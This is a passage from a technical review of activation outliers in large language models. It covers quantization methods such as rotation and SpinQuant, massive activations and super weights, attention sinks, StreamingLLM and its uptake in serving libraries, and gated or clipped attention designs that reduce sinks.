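SmoothQuant's collapse is unsurprising because it was made for 8 bits. The comparison with QUIK is more informative, because rotation did better without keeping any columns in higher precision. Average accuracy on six multiple-choice and word-prediction tasks still fell from 69.8% to 65.6% for the 7B model and from 77.1% to 76.0% for the 70B model. Peak memory during generation fell by a factor of at least 3.6. In 8 bits, both models lost practically no accuracy, even with the simplest rounding and no calibration data.

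Ashkboos and colleagues chose their rotations at random. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, measured outliers by kurtosis, a statistic that is about 3 for a bell curve and grows with the number of extreme values. Random rotation reduced it from above 200 to about 3 in many layers. But when they tried 100 random rotations on a 4-bit Llama-2-7B, the model with the best rotation scored 13 points higher than the one with the worst.

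SpinQuant therefore trains only the rotation, not the weights, to minimise the quantized model's loss. Training took about 25 minutes for Llama-2-7B and 3.5 hours for the 70B model. The 4-bit Llama-2-7B then averaged 64.0% on eight reasoning tasks, compared with 66.9% for the 16-bit model. On Llama-3-8B, which is harder to quantize, the learned rotation closed up to 45% of the accuracy gap that QuaRot had left.

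### Use in serving software and chip formats

All of these methods work on models that are already trained, which makes them easy to adopt. Dettmers and colleagues released LLM.int8() in the bitsandbytes library and built it into Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library for running open models. Lin and colleagues list Hugging Face Transformers, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, Google's Vertex AI, Amazon SageMaker and Intel's Neural Compressor among AWQ's adopters. This list is self-reported and dates from about 2024, but several of the names are standard serving software. *On-Device Qwen2.5* (2025) describes a version of AWQ for the KV260, a small programmable board that can read only 19.2 GB of memory per second.

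Newer chips support number formats that make outliers less of a problem. In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues wrote that integers were the only 8-bit numbers GPUs supported, and they expected 8-bit floating point to do better. A floating-point number uses some of its bits for an exponent, so its steps are small near zero and large far from it. With the common split of five exponent bits and two fraction bits, 0.2 becomes 0.1875 and 60 becomes 56 or 64, so the same table can hold both. Ashkboos and colleagues noted in 2024 that Nvidia's new B200 chip supported 4-bit floating point, and suggested that rotation with 4-bit integers could give a similar speedup on hardware that is much cheaper to build.

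### Massive activations and super weights

Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier features, but each is a single extreme value at one token, whereas an outlier feature is a coordinate with large values across tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a middle layer of Llama-2-7B, the median activation has a magnitude of about 0.2, while the four largest are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. All four occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Sun and colleagues applied the definition of outlier features from LLM.int8() to the 7B and 13B models and found 10 and 25 of them, none in the coordinates with massive activations.

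| | What is large | Effect of setting it to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier feature | One coordinate, in most tokens | Perplexity rises by 600 to 1,000% (all outlier features) |
| Massive activation | One coordinate of one token | Llama-2-13B's perplexity rises from 4.88 to 5,729 (two values) |
| Super weight | One entry of a weight matrix | Perplexity can rise by several orders of magnitude |

In the 7B model, zeroing the four massive activations made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five tasks from 69.0% to 36.8%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect. Sun and colleagues then set the massive activations to their average over 100 texts, and perplexity stayed at 5.47. They concluded that the massive activations work as biases, constants that the model adds regardless of the input.

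They found massive activations in vision transformers too, and suggested that registers are also fixed biases and don't gather information about the image. But Darcet and colleagues' linear model could identify aircraft from a register, so part of the register must vary with the image.

A super weight is a single weight whose removal can severely degrade a model's performance. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) links super weights to activation outliers that persist across layers.

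Protecting super weights doesn't make a model safe to compress, though. The tensor decomposition paper tested compression that replaces a weight matrix with a simpler approximation, and examined how detailed the approximation must be to restore the super weight and the outliers. A layer without a super weight behaved much the same way, so the damage came from something broader in the matrices.

The three kinds are also harder to tell apart in some models. In LLaDA-8B, which generates text by diffusion instead of word by word, *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a single coordinate that is large at every position, up to five times the next largest outlier. Removing this coordinate makes the model repeat itself in loops. Removing the largest coordinate of Llama-3.1-8B, a conventional model of similar size, reduced accuracy only slightly.

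### Where massive activations come from

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*) traced massive activations to one place early in the model by recording what each block adds to the residual stream. In Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward block of the second layer adds these activations. Later blocks add almost nothing to the same coordinates, so the huge values persist until a block near the end adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

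Feed-forward blocks can do this because of their form in most recent models:

$$u = xW_1, \qquad v = xW_2, \qquad \text{ffn}(x) = \left(\text{SiLU}(u) \odot v\right)W_{\text{out}}$$

The block computes two vectors, $u$ and $v$, from the token's vector $x$ and multiplies them entry by entry ($\odot$). SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. Because $u$ and $v$ both depend on $x$, the output can grow with the square of the input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found one input direction that this block amplifies enormously. The affected coordinates all respond to nearly the same direction, so they become large together.

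Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, reached a similar conclusion in other models. In Qwen3-4B, the layer responsible is layer 7, where the normalization step enlarges the first token's vector far more than the others and the feed-forward block amplifies it further. Shi and colleagues used this finding to improve a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B slightly. Masking some coordinates in the input to the attention layers raised its score from 53.8% to 54.3% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 86.7% to 87.5% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge.

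Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrowed the cause of massive activations to one input coordinate. They gave Llama-3.2-1B strings of random tokens and examined the input to the responsible feed-forward block. In one string, coordinate 894 of the first token had a value of 8.8, while every other coordinate was below 2. To test whether this coordinate was the cause, they fed the block random vectors and swapped the largest value into coordinate 894. This produced massive activations, but swapping the value into coordinate 0 or 1742 did not. The coordinate's position varies between models, and they confirmed the effect in six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

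Mao and colleagues dispute part of the account by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, whose derivation assumes that SiLU leaves its input unchanged. They found that this held approximately in only one of their six models. Both groups still trace the cause to a single early feed-forward block. The swapping experiment is strong evidence for the coordinate's role, since random vectors carry no meaning that could explain the result.

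### What the engineers needed to know

The quantization methods were built before any of this research on causes was available, and they don't depend on what the outliers do for the model or why training produces them. LLM.int8() relies on three facts: the large values sit in a few fixed columns, they appear for most tokens, and the model fails without them. SmoothQuant needs only the maximum of each column.

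The engineers still had to look inside the model. The AWQ experiment is good evidence of this, because choosing columns by the size of the weights barely helped, while choosing them by the size of the activations nearly closed the gap. Dettmers and colleagues write that insights from their analysis were critical to developing the method, and the analysis included ablations and a measured gain. Engineers made this finding in the course of their own work, and it counts as an interpretability finding by the definition used here.

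It is less clear that they needed the earlier interpretability research. Dettmers and colleagues cite several earlier studies of outliers, including the one by Kovaleva and colleagues, but another, a 2021 paper by Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues, was about quantizing transformers. Xiao and colleagues credit that paper with the idea of a separate step for each column. So quantization researchers were already finding the outliers themselves, which isn't surprising, since plotting the activations is an obvious thing to do when rounding fails.

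The later methods needed even less knowledge of the outliers. A random Hadamard rotation works wherever the large values are, and SpinQuant optimises the model's final loss without locating them.

The case for crediting interpretability theory is also strongest for rotation. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) of Anthropic started from the theory that individual coordinates of the residual stream should have no special meaning, because a model with rotated coordinates computes the same thing. Real models do have special coordinates, which they tentatively attributed to Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation with a small model that had no special coordinates when trained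 with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. If the outliers' alignment with particular coordinates is an accident of training, rotating it away should lose nothing.

Liu and colleagues name both SliceGPT, a pruning method, and the work of Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic as inspirations for SpinQuant. But Ashkboos and colleagues built QuaRot from SliceGPT and an earlier quantization method, QuIP, and don't cite the Anthropic work, so engineers would very likely have arrived at rotation without it.

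Knowing what the outliers do matters more when the goal is to prevent them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues trained models with explicit biases in the attention layer, the models no longer developed massive activations.

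## Attention sinks and streaming inference

In Llama-2-7B, the first token of a text has massive activations and also receives a large share of later tokens' attention. Researchers at MIT, Meta and elsewhere noticed this attention pattern in 2023, while trying to keep a chatbot running through a conversation longer than any text in its training. Their fix only changes which entries stay in the KV cache, so the model's weights stay the same.

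### The failure of the sliding window

Llama-2 models were trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, which a day-long conversation easily exceeds. Caching the whole conversation takes more and more memory, and the model's predictions break down beyond the length it saw in training. A sliding window uses less memory by keeping the keys and values of only, say, the last 1,024 tokens and dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives. Llama-2-13B needs 0.82 MB of cache per token, so this window takes about 0.84 GB however long the conversation lasts, while a full cache for a 65,000-token book takes 53 GB.

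Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried the sliding window on such a book. The table gives the perplexities they measured for Llama-2-13B with four ways of handling the cache, where $T$ is the length of the text and $L$ is the size of the window.

| Method | What the model can attend to | Computation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | All earlier tokens | $T^2$ | 5,641 |
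| Sliding window | The last $L$ tokens | $TL$ | 5,158 |
| Recomputation | The last $L$ tokens, processed afresh for every new token | $TL^2$ | 5.43 |
| StreamingLLM | The first 4 tokens and the most recent ones | $TL$ | 5.40 |

A perplexity of 5,158 means the model is producing nonsense. Recomputation works but is slow, because the model has to process a whole window of text to generate each token.

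The sliding window's perplexity jumped as soon as the first tokens left the cache. This was puzzling because those tokens seldom mattered to the text. They were often just a start marker or a common word such as "the", according to *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, the lead author's account from MIT HAN Lab.

### What the attention maps showed

Xiao and colleagues then plotted the attention scores of Llama-2-7B, averaged over 256 sentences. In the first two layers, tokens attended mostly to their neighbours. In higher layers, they attended heavily to the first token, whatever it was. Even the 4,096th token often gave more than half of its attention to the first in every layer except the bottom two. The researchers called such tokens attention sinks, a term borrowed from graph theory, where a sink is a node with incoming connections but no outgoing ones.

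"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" attributes the sinks to softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when the head has no relevant information to retrieve. In this account, the excess attention goes to the first tokens because every later token can see them, which gives training more opportunities to turn them into sinks.

The softmax formula also explains why evicting a sink does so much damage. Suppose the first token receives a share $p$ of a head's attention. Once it leaves the cache, its term drops out of the denominator, and the share of every remaining token $j$ becomes

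$$\text{share}_j^{\text{after}} = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k \geq 2} e^{z_k}} = \frac{\text{share}_j^{\text{before}}}{1-p}$$

If the sink is removed, all other attention shares double if it had half of the attention and grow tenfold if it had 90%. In the second case, the head adds a large amount of information that it had almost ignored before. This happens in most layers at once.

Recomputation probably avoids the collapse for the same reason. The model processes the last 1,024 tokens as if they were a complete text, so the first of them can serve as the sink.

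### Position or content

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the first tokens matter because of their meaning or their position. They replaced the first four tokens with line breaks and kept those in the cache with the 1,020 most recent tokens. Perplexity was 5.60, compared with 5.40 for the original four tokens and 5,158 when no initial tokens were kept. They concluded that position matters more than meaning.

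The test is good evidence that the model didn't need the original words, but a line break may not be a neutral substitute. Sun, Chen and colleagues later found that Llama-2-7B also develops massive activations at the first full stop or line break. Four random words would have been a more neutral choice.

### The cache rule

StreamingLLM, the method that Xiao and colleagues built on this finding, divides the cache into two parts. With 1,024 slots, it works as follows:

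1. The first 4 tokens of the text, numbers 0 to 3, fill 4 slots and stay there for good.
2. The next 1,020 tokens, numbers 4 to 1,023, fill the other slots.
3. When token 1,024 arrives, token 4 leaves. When token 1,025 arrives, token 5 leaves, and so on.
4. After 10,000 tokens, the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and tokens 8,980 to 9,999.

StreamingLLM also renumbers the tokens by their place in the cache, so token 8,980 gets position 4 and the newest token, 9,999, gets position 1,023. It does this because most language models encode position through the distance between tokens, and the original distance between tokens 3 and 9,999 is far greater than any in the model's training.

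The implementation depends on the model. Llama-2, Falcon and Pythia rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position, so the software stores the keys before rotation and rotates them again at every step. MosaicML's MPT models adjust each attention score according to distance, so the software only needs to use the new distances. The method doesn't work for models that encode absolute positions.

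### Results on long texts

Xiao and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama-2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia families, with 2.8 to 70 billion parameters. They joined 100 books into one text and ran the models on more than 4 million tokens of it. Perplexity stayed stable, apart from fluctuations at the boundaries between books.

On a single Nvidia A6000 chip, StreamingLLM generated tokens up to 22.2 times as fast as recomputation and used about the same amount of memory. The time per token grew linearly with cache size for StreamingLLM and quadratically for recomputation, so the speedup is greatest with large caches. The speedup would be smaller against a baseline that needs less compute, such as recomputing only occasionally, which the paper doesn't time.

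They also simulated a chat by joining the multiple-choice science questions in the ARC dataset into one long stream. On the easier questions, Llama-2-70B-Chat got 91.29% right when given them one at a time, 91.37% with StreamingLLM, and 0.12% with a plain sliding window. With a full cache, the chip ran out of memory.

The damage from losing the first tokens varied a lot between models, as did the number of tokens needed to repair it. The table shows perplexity on 400,000 tokens. The cache held 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others.

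| Model | No first tokens kept | 1 kept | 2 kept | 4 kept | 8 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |

Falcon and Pythia got clearly worse without their first tokens but didn't collapse. In this table, only Llama-2-7B needed more than two sink tokens, although Xiao and colleagues write that one or two usually aren't enough. They suggest that the models need several sinks because their training texts didn't all begin with the same token. Llama-2's training software added a start marker to each paragraph before cutting the text into pieces, so the first token of each piece was mostly random. This doesn't explain why one token was enough for the other three models.

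### A model with its own sink

If the lack of a consistent first token is the problem, a model that always sees the same one in training should need only that one. Xiao and colleagues trained small models of 160 million parameters from scratch to check this. One was an ordinary model, and another had an extra learned token at the start of every training text. A third used a modified softmax from Evan Miller's essay *Attention Is Off By One*:

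$$\text{softmax}_1(z)_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{1 + \sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The extra 1 in the denominator has the same effect as a token whose key and value are all zeros. That token's score is 0, so it adds $e^0 = 1$ to the denominator, and the head can give it attention without adding anything to the output. Each cell gives the perplexity with a cache of 1,024 tokens.

| Model | No first tokens kept | 1 kept | 2 kept | 4 kept |
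|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Modified softmax | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The model with the learned sink needed only that token, as predicted. The modified softmax didn't remove the dependence on the first tokens, so the model evidently kept using them as sinks. The gain from a learned sink was small, since the ordinary model with one first token had a perplexity of 18.49, against 18.01 with the learned sink. Small models may be a poor test of the gain, because the ordinary one didn't collapse even with no first tokens. The learned sink also made the model much more dependent on a single token, without which its perplexity was 1,235.

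The extra token did no visible harm to the model's general abilities. Accuracy on seven standard tests was 0.3 to 1 point higher with it, which could easily be noise. Adding a second sink token didn't help. The model came to depend on both, and its perplexity rose to 25.73 when only one stayed in the cache. For vision transformers, by contrast, Darcet and colleagues settled on four registers. Xiao and colleagues recommended that developers train future models with one sink token. Some later models have sinks built into the attention formula instead.

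### What the method forgets

StreamingLLM lets a model keep writing fluently, but the model can't use any text that has left the cache. Xiao and colleagues tested this with a stream of 23-token lines of information and regular questions about earlier lines. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a Llama-2-7B model adapted to texts of 32,000 tokens.

| Distance from question to answer | Cache of 2,048 | Cache of 4,096 | Cache of 8,192 | Cache of 16,384 |
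|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 tokens | 85.80 | 84.60 | 81.15 | 77.65 |
| 1,840 tokens | 75.30 | 77.15 | 76.40 | 73.80 |
| 2,300 tokens | 0.00 | 61.60 | 50.10 | 40.50 |
| 4,600 tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 62.75 | 46.90 |
| 9,200 tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 45.70 |
| 18,400 tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Accuracy drops to zero once the answer is further back than the cache reaches. A larger cache also made the model somewhat worse at finding nearby answers, so even the text in the cache isn't fully available to it.

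Perplexity hardly reflects any of this. For Llama-2-7B, it was 9.73 with a cache of 512 tokens, 9.08 with 2,048 and 9.59 with 4,096. Because perplexity barely changes when the model loses seven eighths of its context, it can't show whether the model remembers anything, and neither can the stable perplexity over 4 million tokens.

Keeping only the first four tokens is also too little for long documents. One benchmark shortens documents to 3,500 tokens by default, keeping 1,750 from each end. With that method, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 18.7 on the benchmark's questions about stories, but it scored only 11.6 with StreamingLLM, which kept just four tokens from the beginning. When Xiao and colleagues kept the first 1,750 tokens instead, the score rose to 18.2. They say StreamingLLM is unsuitable for summarising documents or answering questions about long ones.

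### Earlier sightings and similar designs

Others had already seen attention sinks. MIT HAN Lab cites a 2019 study by Kevin Clark and colleagues, who found that heads in BERT gave a surprising amount of attention to full stops and to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. They argued that this was a way for a head to do nothing. Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues, the quantization researchers, reported something similar in 2023 while investigating what caused outliers. In his essay, Miller criticised softmax on the same grounds, calling it a "deafening democracy where abstention is disallowed", and proposed adding 1 to the denominator. Darcet and colleagues at Meta were studying the artifacts in vision transformers that same summer.

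None of these observations came with a method for long conversations. Xiao and colleagues connected the sinks to the collapse of the sliding window. It is well documented that they saw the window fail first, then found the reason in the attention maps and based the cache rule on it.

But engineers could have reached nearly the same rule without attention maps, and some already had. llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers, has a setting called n_keep, which controls how many tokens at the start of a text stay in the cache when it fills up. In early October 2023, days after the StreamingLLM paper appeared, the project's maintainer wrote that setting n_keep to 4 technically already implemented the method. The setting was probably meant to preserve the user's instructions, which usually come first.

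The code in a later llama.cpp change, *server : remove self-extend features*, shows that when the cache is full, the program keeps the first n_keep tokens and, by default, deletes the older half of the rest. With 1,024 slots and four protected tokens, it deletes about 510 tokens at once, whereas StreamingLLM deletes one at a time and always keeps the last 1,020.

*LM-Infinite*, by Chi Han and colleagues, proposed a similar design at the same time, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. It started from a theoretical analysis of why models fail on texts longer than those in training. Its method also keeps the start and the most recent part of the text and changes how the model counts distance. Older designs such as Longformer and BigBird had also combined a local window with a few tokens that every token can attend to, but those models had to be trained from scratch.

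So the design probably didn't depend on the finding. But the finding did show why keeping the start of the text works, and that a few tokens are enough even if they are meaningless, such as four line breaks. Someone who only wanted to preserve the instructions would have had no reason to keep those.

### Adoption and removal

Software makers adopted StreamingLLM within months. According to MIT HAN Lab, Intel added it to its Extension for Transformers in October 2023, which let users generate text endlessly on ordinary processors with three lines of code. In December, a group from Carnegie Mellon, the University of Washington and the company OctoAI used it for endless generation on iPhones.

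StreamingLLM reached Hugging Face Transformers in the same month. A developer had already written a separate module for it. In the Hugging Face post *Attention Sinks in LLMs for endless fluency*, the developer explained the motive, which was that chat assistants use more and more memory and lose fluency in long conversations. Hugging Face rewrote its cache code partly to make StreamingLLM easy to implement, and the new code included a class called SinkCache.

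Nvidia added the method to its serving library TensorRT-LLM, first for Llama models, and its *Release Notes* list it under versions 0.8.0 and 0.9.0. Nvidia's *Multi-Head, Multi-Query, and Group-Query Attention* describes the same rule as the paper. One setting controls the window size, another controls how many "sink tokens" always stay in the cache, and positions are counted within the cache.

Neither library seems to maintain the feature today. In June 2025 a Hugging Face developer, gante (2025), in *[generate] move SinkCache to a custom_generate repo*, moved the already deprecated class out of the main library and into a separate repository, *sink_cache*. The repository's description matches the class in versions of Transformers before 4.53.0, and Hugging Face warns there that the model can't produce anything that depends on discarded text. By September 2025, the repository had one contributor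 and five commits.

In NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM library, StreamingLLM was part of an older core. NVIDIA replaced that core as the default in release 1.0 and dropped its documentation. NVIDIA's *TensorRT-LLM v1.3.0rc23*, the release notes from July 2026, records the old core's removal. The notes don't mention StreamingLLM, but it was very likely removed too. NVIDIA's *Long Sequences*, the library's guide as of April 2026, lists no option for sink tokens.

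llama.cpp's older mechanism has lasted longer. Around November 2025, its *memory* update extended the mechanism to hybrid models, which combine attention with other kinds of layers.

### How current systems handle long contexts

StreamingLLM lets a model keep running past its context limit, but users with long documents or conversations usually want the model to use all of the text. Current systems mostly try to reduce the memory and compute this takes.

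One way is to use sliding windows in only some of the layers. SemiAnalysis' *Sliding window attention* describes the usual arrangement, which alternates windowed layers with layers that attend to the whole text. The cache stops growing in most layers, and information from far back can still reach the output through the others. Because the model is trained with the window, it presumably also learns not to depend on the first tokens in the windowed layers. NVIDIA's library lets engineers set a different window for each layer.

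Other methods change how the software stores or processes the cache. TensorRT-LLM can split a long prompt into chunks and process them alongside other users' requests, so that the long prompt doesn't delay them. NVIDIA's *Running KVBM in TensorRT-LLM* explains how to offload parts of the cache from the chip. The July 2026 version of TensorRT-LLM can also reuse a conversation's stored keys and values instead of processing the same text again, and it supports a form of sparse attention for the Chinese model MiniMax-M3.

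Cache compression is the technique most similar to StreamingLLM. It also discards cache entries but chooses them more selectively, and some methods keep different tokens for different attention heads. Nvidia added general support for cache compression in July 2026 and a specific method, TriAttention, in *TensorRT-LLM v1.3.0rc24* the following month.

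## Attention sinks and the redesign of the attention layer

StreamingLLM keeps attention sinks in the cache without changing the model. Engineers have also changed the attention layer so that a model either doesn't need a sink or has one built in. Whether that is safe depends on what sinks do, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

### Softmax and the need to attend somewhere

Xiao and colleagues attributed attention sinks to softmax, which forces each head's attention weights to sum to one. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested this by training many small models and changing one thing at a time. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. In Llama-3-8B, 99% of heads have a sink on ordinary text, and 91% do when the input is a string of random tokens.

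Their own models had about 60 million parameters and developed sinks early in training, between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Sinks formed with every position encoding they tried and wherever they put the normalization step, but the attention formula did make a difference. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, is an alternative to softmax that turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores, so a head can give every token a weight near 0.

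| Attention formula | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Softmax plus a learned key whose value is zero | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Softmax plus a learned value but no key | 17.5% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, scores don't sum to 1 | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, scores rescaled to sum to 1 | 30.2% | 3.74 |

The two sigmoid models differ only in whether the scores must sum to 1, so comparing them is a good test of that requirement's effect. The result also held at 1 billion parameters, where 45.1% of heads had a sink with softmax and 2.5% with unscaled sigmoid. However, the sigmoid model's loss was slightly worse (3.10 against 3.07).

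The learned key shows that heads use a sink to place spare attention where it adds little or nothing to the residual stream. The key's value was fixed at zero, and the spare attention moved there from the first token. Gu and colleagues then gave the key a large fixed value, which a head would have to add to its output every time it attended there, and the heads went back to using the first token. In Llama-3-8B, too, the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens, so a head that attends to it adds close to nothing to the residual stream.

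### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that heads so often do nothing because deep models would otherwise mix their tokens too much. Over many attention layers, the vectors would become increasingly alike, and the model would lose the differences between tokens.

They prove an upper bound on how strongly a small change in one token can affect another. The bound sums over all the paths information can take through the layers, weighting each path by the product of the attention shares along it. If every head gives 80% of its attention to the first token, at most 20% is left for any other token, so a two-layer path between other tokens has a weight of at most 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

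The bound predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a strong sink (more than 80% of attention) is 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Small models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many. But Gu and colleagues had earlier compared five model families using the 30% threshold and found that sinks grew with size only in Pythia.

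Barbero and colleagues also tested the idea on Google's Gemma 7B by changing one word of a prompt, from "greatest" to "best", and measuring how far the vectors of the other tokens moved. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker that normally serves as the sink. This evidence is limited, because a model that always had a start marker in training may break down without one, which could explain some of the extra spread. In their own small models of that kind, removing the marker raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

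One concrete example is a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to the start marker, which has the smallest value vector. The head behaves like an if-else statement whose "else" branch does nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that attention sinks are necessary for trigger-conditional tasks, and limits this claim to softmax models.

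### Sinks as an implicit gate

If attention sinks are a way of switching heads off, a model with a more direct way to do so shouldn't need them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this on Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. They multiplied the attention output by a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1, and varied what the gate could depend on.

| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
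|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Depends on the token's current vector, one per coordinate | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Depends on the token's current vector, one per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Depends on the token's current vector, one for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed after training, one per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Depends only on position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |

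Sinks nearly disappeared only when each head had its own gate and the gate could respond to the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that a sink is an implicit gate, which a model learns because the standard architecture lacks an explicit one. This conclusion fits the Gemma apostrophe head well and is also compatible with the over-mixing explanation, since a closed gate limits mixing just as a sink does.

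The two accounts disagree about how text length affects sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained some models only on the predictions from position 1,024 onwards, which left the perplexity at 10.1 but cut the sink ratio from 46.0% to 13.0%. Training only on positions 2,048 to 4,096 cut the ratio to 1.2%. They infer that models learn from short contexts to use sinks to ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. On the over-mixing account, models trained only on long contexts should have the strongest sinks. Barbero and colleagues varied the maximum context length of their small models, not the minimum, so the experiments don't contradict each other directly, but over-mixing alone doesn't explain both results.

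### How massive activations and gradients fit in

Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur on the same tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layers apply the same matrices to it in every text. This steers nearly any first token towards the direction that an early feed-forward block amplifies. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary item in the first position, and in all seven models they tested, more than 98% of the items developed massive activations.

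The normalization step before each attention layer then divides the vector by its length. If two coordinates are in the thousands and the others are around 0.2, the others end up close to zero. The first token therefore enters each attention layer as almost the same vector whatever the word is, and a head can learn queries that match the token's nearly constant key.

Massive activations make attention sinks easier to form but aren't necessary. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues added a second normalization step at the end of each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while the sink ratio barely changed (44.7%). Head size mattered much more. The sink ratio was 4.1% with 8 dimensions per key and 46.0% with 128, probably because a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from the others.

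This raises the question of why training produces such extreme values if sinks can do without them. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, looked for the answer in the gradients, the signals that training sends backwards through the network to adjust the weights. A head's output for token $t$ is the sum of the values $v_s$ weighted by the attention shares $a_{ts}$, so the gradient that reaches a value is

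$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at the output for token $t$. If 1,000 later tokens each give half of their attention to the first token, its value receives half of 1,000 gradients added together. In open models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

Normalization can damp this because, during backpropagation, it divides the gradient by roughly the length of the vector. A vector that is 100 times longer passes back a gradient about 100 times smaller. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that the model develops massive activations during training as a damper.

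They tested the idea by shrinking small value vectors, which sink tokens tend to have, so that less gradient flowed back through them. In a model with 300 million parameters, the first token's typical gradient ratio fell from 40.3 to 5.6. The sinks remained, but the massive activations shrank considerably. The massive activations also shrank in a control model where the change affected only the gradients, not the forward computation. This control makes the evidence that gradients play a causal role quite strong, at least in small models.

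When a model with 1 billion parameters had to retrieve several items from a text of 8,192 tokens, it also got more right with the change (62.0%) than without it (48.3%). Results on harder tests with a single item were mixed.

### Helping heads do nothing

Engineers used the switching-off idea before most of this theory existed. In *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort of the phone-chip maker Qualcomm set out to remove the outliers that spoil 8-bit rounding. In a BERT model, they found that more than 97% of the outliers occurred at separator tokens, full stops and commas. One head in the layers with the most outliers gave almost all of its attention to such tokens, whose values were close to zero.

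They explained the outliers as a side effect of trying to do nothing:

1. A head that should leave a token unchanged puts its attention on tokens with tiny values.
2. Softmax never gives a share of exactly zero. To bring the other shares close to zero, the score of the uninformative token has to be far above the rest.
3. A normalization step limits the size of the numbers that enter the attention layer, so the previous feed-forward block has to produce an enormous value to create that gap.
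4. Because the unwanted shares never reach zero, training keeps pushing the outliers higher.

Bondarenko and colleagues proposed two changes, each of which gives a head another way to do nothing. Clipped softmax stretches the shares slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{clipped}(z) = \text{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\cdot\text{softmax}(z)+\gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

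With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.03$, every attention share below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. Gated attention keeps softmax and multiplies each head's output by a sigmoid gate. A small learned layer computes the gate from the token's vector. In BERT-base, giving every head a gate adds less than 0.009% to the model's parameters per attention layer.

Models were trained from scratch with each change, and then their weights and activations were rounded to 8 bits. Each table cell gives the result before and after rounding.

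| Model (measure) | Standard attention | Clipped softmax | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (perplexity) | 4.49 → 1,294 | 4.39 → 4.52 | 4.45 → 4.65 |
| OPT, 125 million parameters (perplexity) | 15.84 → 21.18 | 16.29 → 37.20 | 15.55 → 16.02 |
| Vision transformer (ImageNet accuracy) | 80.75 → 69.24 | 80.89 → 79.77 | 81.01 → 79.82 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters (perplexity) | 12.13 → 990 | – | 12.21 → 29.95 |

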